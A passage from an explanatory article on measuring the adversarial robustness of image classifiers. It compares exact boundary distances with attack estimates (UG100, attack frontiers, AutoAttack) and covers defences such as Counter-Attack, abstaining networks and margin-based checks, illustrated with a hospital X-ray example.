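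The whole project, including test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours. That averages a little over one hour on one processor core for each of the roughly 40,000 pairs of an image and a network.

On average over the nine networks, the attacks overestimated the exact mean distance by 4.09% for MNIST and 2.21% for CIFAR-10. The next table shows each network's overestimate and, in brackets, the share of images for which the solver found the exact distance.

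| Architecture | Parameters | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial, with steadier ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 79,510 | 1.51% (95.4%) | 2.48% (99.6%) | 2.14% (82.5%) |
| MNIST B | 2,674 | 3.38% (74.6%) | 4.34% (85.7%) | 4.80% (75.6%) |
| MNIST C | 3,098 | 4.52% (86.2%) | 8.76% (97.3%) | 4.84% (95.6%) |
| CIFAR-10 A | 18,234 | 1.62% (81.2%) | 4.42% (82.5%) | 0.26% (92.7%) |
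| CIFAR-10 B | 11,330 | 1.44% (56.3%) | 3.17% (58.9%) | 1.38% (81.7%) |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,922 | 2.11% (100%) | 3.10% (100%) | 2.35% (100%) |

For all six architectures, attacks overestimated the distance more after adversarial training than after ordinary training, and adversarially trained models are the ones on which people are most likely to measure distances. The budgets used in adversarial training were small, 2/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for MNIST, so the results do not show how much attacks overestimate the distance on models trained at 8/255.

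The estimates were also highly predictable. Marro and Lombardi fitted a straight line between the attacks' distances and the exact ones and measured the fit with R², which is 1 when every point lies on the line. The average R² was 0.992 for MNIST and 0.997 for CIFAR-10. An R² of 0.992 means the typical error left after correcting the estimates with this line is about 9% of the standard deviation of the distances. If the standard deviation for a hospital's X-rays were 4 levels, the typical error would be about 0.36 levels.

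For 98.40% of the CIFAR-10 images, the estimate was within one brightness level (1/255) of the exact distance, compared with 79.81% for MNIST. This standard is easy to meet on CIFAR-10, where many of the distances are only a few levels. The fast gradient sign method alone came within one level for 69% of the CIFAR-10 images, even though it overestimated the distance by 32% on average.

The same attacks did about as well with less computation. They overestimated the true distance by 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10, with an R² of 0.990 and 0.998. This took about eight hours on one desktop computer with a consumer graphics card, or less than a second per pair of image and network. Marro and Lombardi suggest that more computation does not necessarily make the estimates more predictable, but say that this needs further tests.

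### What each attack adds to the pool

The pool's estimates were much closer to the true distance than any single attack's. The pool included the Basic Iterative Method, a forerunner of projected gradient descent, and the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary towards the original. The table gives the mean overestimate of each attack alone, and of the pool without that attack.

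| Attack | MNIST, alone | MNIST, pool without it | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, pool without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 11.0% | 4.26% | 19.4% | 2.50% |
| Basic Iterative Method | 10.9% | 4.35% | 20.0% | 2.21% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 4.65% | 10.7% | 3.83% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 6.76% | 509% | 2.54% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 4.33% | 6.1% | 4.02% |
| Fast gradient sign | 44.4% | 4.09% | 31.8% | 2.21% |
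| Uniform random noise | 414% | 4.09% | 1,207% | 2.21% |
| All seven | | 4.09% | | 2.21% |

Brendel–Bethge is only the fourth-best attack on MNIST, but removing it worsens the pool's distance estimates the most. It probably succeeds on images where the other attacks fail, since it approaches the boundary from the other side. Projected gradient descent is one of the two best attacks on MNIST, but removing it makes little difference because the Basic Iterative Method searches in almost the same way. Random noise and the fast gradient sign method don't measurably improve the pool's estimates.

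A setting that uses more computation can also make an attack worse. Brendel–Bethge overestimated CIFAR-10 distances by 509% with 5,000 very small steps, but by only 51% with 200 larger ones. Other attacks in the pool mostly made up for this failure, but an evaluator who used only the 5,000-step version would get estimates about six times the true distance.

### Limits of UG100

The networks had to be small enough for the solver, and they are much less accurate than the models people use. Their accuracy on unaltered images ranged from 83.69% to 95.87% on MNIST and from 32.27% to 55.81% on CIFAR-10. The attacks may do worse on larger networks, whose boundaries can have more complicated shapes. UG100 also includes no network that masks its gradients.

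The comparison also leaves out every case in which the solver did not reach an exact answer. These make up 11.95% of cases for MNIST and 16.30% for CIFAR-10, and more than 40% for two of the CIFAR-10 networks. Since exact tests tend to take longer at larger budgets, the excluded images are probably farther from the boundary than average. It is unknown whether the attacks overestimate the distance more on these images.

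To check whether the correction works on new images, Marro and Lombardi fitted the quantile regression described earlier on four-fifths of the images and tested it on the rest. They aimed for a corrected distance that is too large for only 1% of images. With the more computationally intensive setting, the measured share averaged between 0.91% and 1.22% for every network. With the less intensive setting, it rose to 4.14% for one CIFAR-10 network, although the attacks overestimated that network's distances by only 0.18%. A correction may therefore need testing on new images even when the estimates are almost exact.

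### AutoAttack and certified accuracy

For somewhat larger networks, evaluators can compare AutoAttack with a verifier at a single budget. The true robust accuracy lies between AutoAttack's figure and the certified accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports both for its seven-layer networks trained with interval bounds:

| Test images | ℓ∞ budget | AutoAttack | Certified | Difference |
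|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 points |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 points |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 points |

AutoAttack therefore overestimates robust accuracy by at most 3.31 points on these networks, and some of that gap may come from robust images that the verifier failed to prove robust. But training that makes a network easy to verify may also make it easy to attack accurately. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, AutoAttack gave 41.99%, while the verifier proved nothing for the images tried. The comparison therefore provides almost no information about AutoAttack's error on that network, which is closer to the models on public leaderboards.

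### The attack frontier

Without exact distances, evaluators can still measure how much an attack misses compared with other attacks. AttackBench, a benchmark for attacks, introduced such a measure, and Scionis and colleagues extend it to attack pools. The attack frontier is the smallest distance that any attack in a large pool finds for each input, together with the robustness curve drawn from these distances. The Attack Optimality Index then compares an attack's curve with the frontier:

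index = (A₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A₀ − area under the frontier)

Each area covers budgets from zero to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. A₀ is that final budget multiplied by the model's ordinary accuracy, which gives the area for an attack that never succeeds. Such an attack has an index of 0%, and an attack that matches the frontier has an index of 100%.

For the three X-rays in the earlier example of an attack pool, the frontier reaches zero at 9.2 levels. If the model labels all three correctly, A₀ is 9.2, and each area is the mean distance with larger distances counted as 9.2:

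| | Distances | Area | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2.1, 7, 9.9 | 6.10 | 84% |
| Attack B | 3, 5.2, 11 | 5.80 | 92% |
| Attack C | 2.6, 6, 9.2 | 5.93 | 88% |
| Frontier | 2.1, 5.2, 9.2 | 5.50 | 100% |

AttackBench gives each attack the same number of queries and scores it separately. Scionis and colleagues instead score ensembles of attacks as a whole, after selecting them with a greedy algorithm on 17 models. When they tested these ensembles on 13 other models, the average index changed by less than 0.4 points, so the choice of attacks was not specific to the original models.

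### Ensembles compared with AutoAttack

To calculate AutoAttack's index, Scionis and colleagues joined its results at the ten budgets mentioned earlier with straight lines. Where the true curve flattens out, such lines lie slightly above it, which lowers AutoAttack's index a little. These are the results for the 13 held-out models, with AutoAttack's averages calculated from the published scores:

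| Norm | AutoAttack, mean index | Ensemble, 4,000 queries | Ensemble, 12,000 queries | Models on which the larger ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 |

The ensembles were designed to do well over the whole curve, and their results are more mixed at the single budget for which people normally use AutoAttack. With 12,000 queries in ℓ2, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models, lowering robust accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average. On one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble, so AutoAttack overestimated it by at least 4.8 points. In ℓ1, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 models.

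In ℓ∞, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. The ensemble matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13 models, and robust accuracy was 0.2 points higher on average under the ensemble. AutoAttack also used fewer queries, at most about 6,700 per image compared with the ensemble's 12,000, but they measure robust accuracy only at that budget. An evaluator who needs only that figure therefore has little reason to replace AutoAttack, but the ensemble is better for measuring distances or the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget.

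### What an index near 100% does not show

The frontier is only the best result of the attacks tried, so if they all miss the nearest part of the boundary, the frontier does too. The UG100 pool would have an index of 100% against its own frontier, although its MNIST distances were 4.09% too large. In the example with three X-rays, where the true distances were 2, 5 and 9 levels, adding a perfect attack to the pool would move the frontier and lower the old pool's index from 100% to about 97%.

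A few very robust images can also inflate the index. Suppose the model labels every image correctly and the largest distance on the frontier is five times the mean. An attack whose distances average 4% above the frontier then has an index of about 99%, because A₀ is large compared with the error. An attack may therefore score 99% even with an average error as large as the one in UG100.

An ensemble with a high index can still miss adversarial examples. On the ImageNet model I6, the larger ensemble has an ℓ∞ index of 99.37%. At a budget of 4/255, it left 33.1% of the 1,000 images correctly classified, while AutoAttack left 32.2%. AutoAttack therefore found adversarial examples within the budget for at least nine images for which the ensemble found none.

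Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the index is relative to their pool. Testing the ensembles on new models does not remove this limit, because the same attacks also produced the frontier for those models. The index helps in choosing a combination that needs little compute and does nearly as well as the whole pool, but the physician cannot use it to determine how far the estimate for her patient's X-ray is from the true distance.

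### Checking FAB distances with AutoAttack

Another check compares one attack's distance estimates with AutoAttack's robust accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues used FAB, with no limit on the perturbation, to estimate the ℓ∞ distance of all 10,000 test images for a range of adversarially trained models, most of them from RobustBench. They then calculated the share of the test images that were correctly classified and had an estimated distance above 8/255. If both attacks were perfect, this share would equal AutoAttack's robust accuracy at 8/255.

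The two figures differed by 1.3 percentage points on average for CIFAR-10 models and 0.48 for CIFAR-100 models. This is good agreement for networks far too large for computing exact distances. However, the methods are not independent, because FAB is one of AutoAttack's four attacks, so an image on which all four fail would count as robust in both figures.

The check also covers only one budget, 8/255. If an image is 2 levels from the boundary and FAB reports 6, both attacks correctly place it below 8, so the comparison doesn't detect the threefold error. The agreement therefore supports using FAB to sort images at 8/255, but is much weaker evidence that each distance is accurate.

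## Using boundary distance to judge a prediction as it is made

Robust accuracy is measured on a test set, which does not include the physician's patient. If she could estimate the boundary distance of the new X-ray before relying on its label, she could treat a fragile prediction differently from a robust one. Marro (2022), in *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings*, suggests rejecting a fragile input, asking the sender for more information, or passing the case to a slower but more reliable judge, such as a person. The hospital could also save such images to train the next version of the model. Ngnawé and colleagues add that these estimates can help decide which cases need attention first.

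Such a check cannot replace safeguards against misdiagnosis, because a robust prediction can still be wrong.

### Counter-Attack

Counter-Attack, the system by Marro and Lombardi mentioned earlier, attacks every input that the model receives:

1. The model labels the input.
2. An untargeted attack searches for the nearest input with a different label.
3. If that input is within a chosen radius ε, the system flags the original input. Otherwise, it returns the label.

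If the radius is 3 brightness levels, an X-ray with a boundary distance of 5 levels keeps its label, and one with a distance of 2 levels is flagged.

If the attack is exact, nobody can switch the label with a change of up to ε without causing a flag. The proof relies on distance being the same in both directions:

1. Suppose an attacker turns an X-ray x into x′, which is at most ε away and has a different label.
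2. Since x′ is within ε of x, x is also within ε of x′.
3. An exact attack on x′ must therefore find x, or an even closer input with a different label.
4. The system flags x′.

The hospital never needs to see the original X-ray. The printed theorem covers attacks with a radius "greater than or equal to" ε, but its proof is for a radius of at most ε.

The guarantee does not cover attackers who only need an input to be flagged. Someone who wants to waste radiologists' time can move many X-rays close to the boundary, and the system will flag them all.

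A check in one norm gives some protection in others. A perturbation's ℓ∞ size never exceeds its ℓ1 or ℓ2 size, so an ℓ∞ check at ε also covers ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes of up to ε. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 check also covers ℓ∞ changes, but only up to a size that shrinks as the number of pixels grows. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so an ℓ2 check at 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255.

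### Exact attacks, heuristic attacks and lower bounds

What a flag means depends on how the system searches:

| Method | If it flags the input | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Exact attack | the label changes within ε | the label never changes within ε |
| Heuristic attack | the label changes within ε | the attack may have missed a change |
| Proven lower bound on the distance | the bound may be too loose | the label never changes within ε |

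The guarantee against attackers depends on the last column, so it holds for an exact attack or a lower bound but not for a heuristic attack. A hospital could combine the methods by first running a quick heuristic attack and flagging every input on which it succeeds. It could then run a verifier on the remaining predictions and have a radiologist review any that the verifier could not prove robust.

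An attacker can search for an altered X-ray for which a heuristic attack overestimates the boundary distance. Marro argues that this search takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to simulate the check on every candidate. The hospital also has full access to its own model, while the attacker has at best a perfect copy. He acknowledges that neither advantage makes the search impossible.

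Earlier defences also ran an attack on each input, but used it to look for supposed signs of tampering. One, for example, relied on the assumption that adversarial examples take more steps to attack than ordinary images. Marro lists five such defences, two of which other researchers had already broken. Counter-Attack requires no assumptions about what adversarial examples look like, but its heuristic version still relies on the attack finding a nearby boundary point if there is one.

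The hospital can correct the estimated distances as described earlier, but Marro warns that a complicated correction may have flaws that an attacker can exploit.

### Changes larger than the radius

Suppose an input is a single number, the decision boundary is at 0, and the check has a radius of 3. An attacker starts from an honest input at −4 and moves it to the right:

| Size of the move | Where the input ends | Label | Flag |
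|---|---|---|---|
| less than 1 | left of −3 | original | no |
| 1 to just under 4 | −3 to just below 0 | original | yes |
| 4 to 7 | 0 to 3 | changed | yes |
| more than 7 | right of 3 | changed | no |

A move of 9 leaves the input at a distance of 5, well away from the boundary, and the system can't distinguish it from an unaltered input at 5. The distance of a received input therefore doesn't prove where it started, unless the hospital can limit how far an attacker could have moved it.

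In the example, the attacker has to move the input by more than 4 + 3 = 7. The same reasoning applies to images. A straight line between two images with different labels crosses the boundary, and the crossing point is at least as far from each image as that image's boundary distance. The two images are therefore at least the sum of their boundary distances apart. An unflagged image has a boundary distance greater than ε, so an attacker must change the honest image by more than its boundary distance plus ε to reach an unflagged image with a different label. If the honest image would also pass the check, its distance exceeds ε, so the change must exceed 2ε.

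On a line, the attacker only has to go far enough. With thousands of pixels and a complicated boundary, finding an unflagged point can be much harder. The system only has to determine whether any input within ε has a different label. The attacker has to find an altered image with a different label for which every input within ε shares that label. Marro and Lombardi prove that this is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for ReLU networks, like the problem of finding robust weights. Their proof for ℓ∞ turns a logic problem into a network:

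1. The problem has two groups of variables. It asks whether some setting of the first group makes a formula false for every setting of the second.
2. Each input value, between 0 and 1, encodes one variable from each group. The half it falls in gives the first variable, and the quarter within that half gives the second.
3. The network predicts class 1 where the formula is true, and also wherever any value is exactly 1/2. The attacker starts with all values at 1/2, has a budget of 1/2, and needs an unflagged point in class 0.
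4. The check's radius is between 1/4 and 1/2. The attacker must keep every value farther than this from 1/2, or the check will find class 1 there. From such a point, the check can reach both quarters of the half that each value is in, but not the other half.
5. The attacker's point therefore fixes the first group of variables, while the check covers every setting of the second. An unflagged point in class 0 exists exactly when the logic problem has a solution.

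Running the exact check is only NP-complete, so fooling it is harder than running it in the worst case. Usually the reverse is true, and attacking a model is easier than training a robust one. However, Marro and Lombardi expect the check to be easy to fool in practice when the attacker's budget is much larger than ε.

### The cost and the number of flags

Counter-Attack runs a new search for every input. The largest attack pool described earlier uses up to 12,000 passes through the model per image. At 10 milliseconds per pass, the search takes up to two minutes, which may be acceptable for an X-ray but not for a car's camera. Exact attacks can take hours even on small networks.

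Smaller pools of attacks need less computation and may be almost as predictable. In the UG100 tests, the Basic Iterative Method, Brendel–Bethge and Carlini–Wagner together had an R² of at least 0.986 in three of four combinations of data set and attack settings, and 0.935 in the fourth. Marro and Lombardi report that DeepFool gives adequate results with very few calls to the model.

Flags on unaltered inputs may be a bigger problem than computing time. An exact check flags every input whose boundary distance is at most ε, altered or not. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, it would flag at least 98 of the Tübingen study's 100 photographs on the ordinary network and at least 12 on the adversarially trained one. The check is almost useless on the ordinary network at this radius because it sends nearly every photograph to a person. Marro and Lombardi therefore describe Counter-Attack as a complement to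 robust training, not a replacement for it.

Robust accuracy helps predict the number of flags. An honest input gets a correct label and no flag exactly when the model classifies it correctly under every perturbation of up to ε. At 8/255, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench would therefore return a correct label without a flag for about 74% of honest images. The check would flag between 20% and 26% of honest images, depending on how many of the misclassified ones are within 8/255 of the boundary.

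### Networks that abstain

Some networks include a similar check in their own output. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an extra class that means "no answer". Its score is the highest that any rival class could effectively reach if the image changed by ε:

score for no answer = highest value, over the other classes, of (class's score + (K₁ + K₂) × ε)

K₁ and K₂ are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the scores of the predicted class and the other class can change. Suppose the X-ray model scores "pneumonia" 2.1 and "normal" 0.4, and both constants are 5. At ε = 0.1, the extra class scores 0.4 + (5 + 5) × 0.1 = 1.4, so the network predicts "pneumonia". At ε = 0.2, the extra class scores 2.4, so the network abstains. Whenever the network doesn't abstain, its prediction is provably robust at ε.

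This gives a lower-bound check, like the one in the earlier table, but it takes almost no computation at prediction time because Leino and colleagues use one set of constants for all inputs and can calculate them in advance. By the same reasoning as before, if the network labels two inputs differently and abstains on neither, they are more than 2ε apart.

The constants must be small, or the network will abstain too often. During training, "no answer" always counts as wrong, which encourages the network to separate the classes without making its scores unnecessarily steep. On MNIST, Leino and colleagues obtained a certified accuracy of 63% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. They also prove that if a network can certify a finite set of inputs with separate constants for each input, there is another network that gives those inputs the same labels and can certify them all with the same constants everywhere,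 but training may not find it.

*Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) extends the design to weaker forms of robustness, so the network abstains only when it cannot certify the weaker property. The network's estimate combines the Lipschitz constants of its layers, so it can be loose, and the network may reject more inputs than necessary. A hospital can add Counter-Attack to a model it already has, but an abstaining network usually needs special training.

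### Detecting and classifying adversarial examples

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that letting a classifier reject altered images, instead of labelling them correctly, at most doubles the size of the perturbation it can withstand, if computing time does not matter.

He calls a detector robust at an honest input if it labels that input correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that labels every altered version within ε/2 correctly:

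1. Run the detector on the received image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search within ε/2 for an image that it does not reject, and use that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because the unperturbed original is within ε/2 of the input and the detector accepts it. Any other image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector must label it correctly too. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

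The reverse construction is the same check as Counter-Attack, with a radius of ε/2. If a classifier is correct and robust at ε/2 for an unaltered image, the check accepts that image. As shown above, any accepted image with a different label is more than ε away. The top CIFAR-10 model would give a detector that resists changes of up to 16/255 on about 74% of images, if the model's robust accuracy figure at 8/255 is accurate. However, the detector would also label only about 74% of unaltered images correctly, because it rejects any image whose label can be changed within 8/255.

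Tramèr used the reduction to test published claims. For 12 of 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector reportedly achieved 75% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, while the best known classifier had 30%. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that did not try to avoid detection.

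The implied classifier may take far too long to run, so the reduction does not prove that these claims are false. But Tramèr points to evidence that a lack of training data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power does, and he knows of no way to make a model more robust just by running it for longer. Certified results closely fit the predicted factor of two. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% at 8/255.

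The reduction works only for distance measures that obey the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a patch's size does not, so the reduction does not cover attacks that place a patch on an image.

### Margin consistency

Running an attack on every input is too slow for some uses, while the logit margin is available as soon as the model makes its prediction. The margin does not determine the boundary distance, as the earlier examples showed, but a hospital that wants to find its most fragile predictions only needs the two measures to rank inputs in the same order.

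Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if, for every pair of inputs, the one with the smaller boundary distance also has the smaller logit margin, and equal distances go with equal margins. They prove that this is exactly the condition under which the margin can separate fragile predictions from robust ones at every budget. Three X-rays illustrate why:

| | X-ray 1 | X-ray 2 | X-ray 3 |
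|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary distance, in levels | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Logit margin, consistent model | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Logit margin, inconsistent model | 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

At a budget of 5 levels, X-rays 1 and 2 are fragile. In the consistent model, a margin threshold of 1.1 picks out exactly these two. In general, the right threshold is the margin of the fragile input that is farthest from the boundary. In the inconsistent model, any threshold high enough to include X-ray 2 also wrongly includes X-ray 3. The same problem occurs whenever margin ranks two inputs in the wrong order and the budget falls between their distances. At a budget of 3 levels, a threshold of 0.4 still works for both models, so a few reversals may do little harm.

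Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten doesn't affect margin consistency, because the order of the margins stays the same. A small Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee margin consistency. If the margin can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, an input at distance 1 from the decision boundary could have a margin of 0.9 while an input at distance 2 has a margin of 0.1.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the layers before the last one roughly preserve distances, up to a constant factor. The last layer is linear, so the formula for linear models gives the distance from its input to the decision boundary. If the weight vectors of all classes are equally far apart, the logit margin is proportional to this distance. In the models they tested, using the exact distance instead of the logit margin made little difference.

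### How well the logit margin finds fragile predictions

Real models are only approximately margin-consistent. Ngnawé and colleagues compared the logit margins of 32 adversarially trained models with the FAB distances described earlier. They measured the agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of inputs that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a value of 0.75 means that 87.5% of pairs are in the same order.

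In 30 of the models, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85, although the paper's text gives a maximum of 0.86. The next table lists some of the models under the paper's labels. The fourth column gives the probability that a random fragile prediction at 8/255 has a smaller margin than a random robust one. The last column gives the share of robust predictions that fall below a margin threshold high enough to catch 95% of the fragile ones.

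| Model | Data set | Rank correlation | Fragile has the smaller margin | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI0 | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% |
| XU80 | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| MR0 | CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 93.0% | 29.8% |
| WA80 | CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 96.8% | 17.6% |
| AD10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 97.9% | 13.3% |
| RA11 | CIFAR-100 | 0.85 | 98.0% | 12.4% |

Suppose a hospital has a model that performs like WA80 and receives 1,000 X-rays, 300 of which have fragile predictions. The threshold would catch 285 of these, but it would also flag about 123 of the 700 robust predictions. The hospital could run an attack on the 408 flagged X-rays to remove many of the false alarms, but this would not recover the 15 fragile predictions that the threshold missed.

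The results were similar for ten CIFAR-10 models trained for ℓ2, which had correlations of 0.66 to 0.80, and for five ImageNet models, tested on 1,000 images each, which had correlations of 0.63 to 0.78. All of these figures rely on FAB's estimates of the distance, so estimation errors could make the agreement look stronger or weaker than it is.

The two exceptions, DI0 and XU80, come from training methods designed to increase boundary distances directly. This may not be the cause, since the ℓ2 version of DI0 had a correlation of 0.66. High robust accuracy does not rule out a weak correlation. XU80 has the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19 CIFAR-10 models in the main test, but the threshold that catches 95% of its fragile predictions would also flag most of its robust ones. A hospital therefore has to measure the correlation on its own model before relying on the logit margin.

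For models like these, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, using the values that enter the last layer as input. They used 5,000 training images whose distances had been measured with FAB, and kept 1,000 of those images for validation. The correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.57 for DI0 and from 0.43 to 0.62 for XU80. The false alarm rate fell to 51.1% for DI0 and 33.0% for XU80, but both rates are still higher than those of nearly all the other models.

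The margin can also help estimate robust accuracy with fewer attacks. The evaluator attacks a random sample of test images, such as 500, and chooses the margin threshold that best reproduces the sample's robust accuracy. The estimate for the full test set is the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a margin above this threshold. With 300 attacked images, the average error was below 2 percentage points for most models. The estimate was inaccurate for DI0 and XU80. The method may reduce the number of attacks only modestly, because reporting the robust accuracy of 300 random images would give an average sampling error of about 2.3 points if the true figure were 60%.

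### Inputs made to defeat the logit margin

The correlations come from unaltered test images, and an attacker can look for images on which the two orders differ. Ngnawé and colleagues checked the adversarial examples that FAB had produced while measuring distances. For each model tested, at least 99% of these examples had margins below the threshold that catches 95% of fragile predictions. But FAB looks for the smallest successful perturbation, so its examples lie very close to the boundary, where the margin is close to zero. An attacker can use a larger perturbation to move an image further past the boundary.

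Suppose the logit margin shrinks by 0.1 per level as an X-ray approaches the boundary, then grows by 1 per level on the other side. The hospital wants to flag X-rays within 8 levels of the boundary, so it sets the margin threshold at 0.8. An attacker takes an X-ray 1 level from the boundary and moves it 2 levels, to 1 level beyond the boundary. Its margin is now 1, so it passes. An exact Counter-Attack check at 8 levels would flag it. If none of the hospital's test images lie on the steep side, the hospital would not see this weakness in the rank correlation.

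Ngnawé and colleagues leave specially crafted inputs to future research. An evaluator could create such inputs with an attack that maximises the margin of a wrong class within the budget, then count how many pass the threshold. Ngnawé and colleagues also warn that training a network long after it has stopped making errors on the training images may weaken margin consistency, because the values entering the last layer become almost identical for all images of a class.
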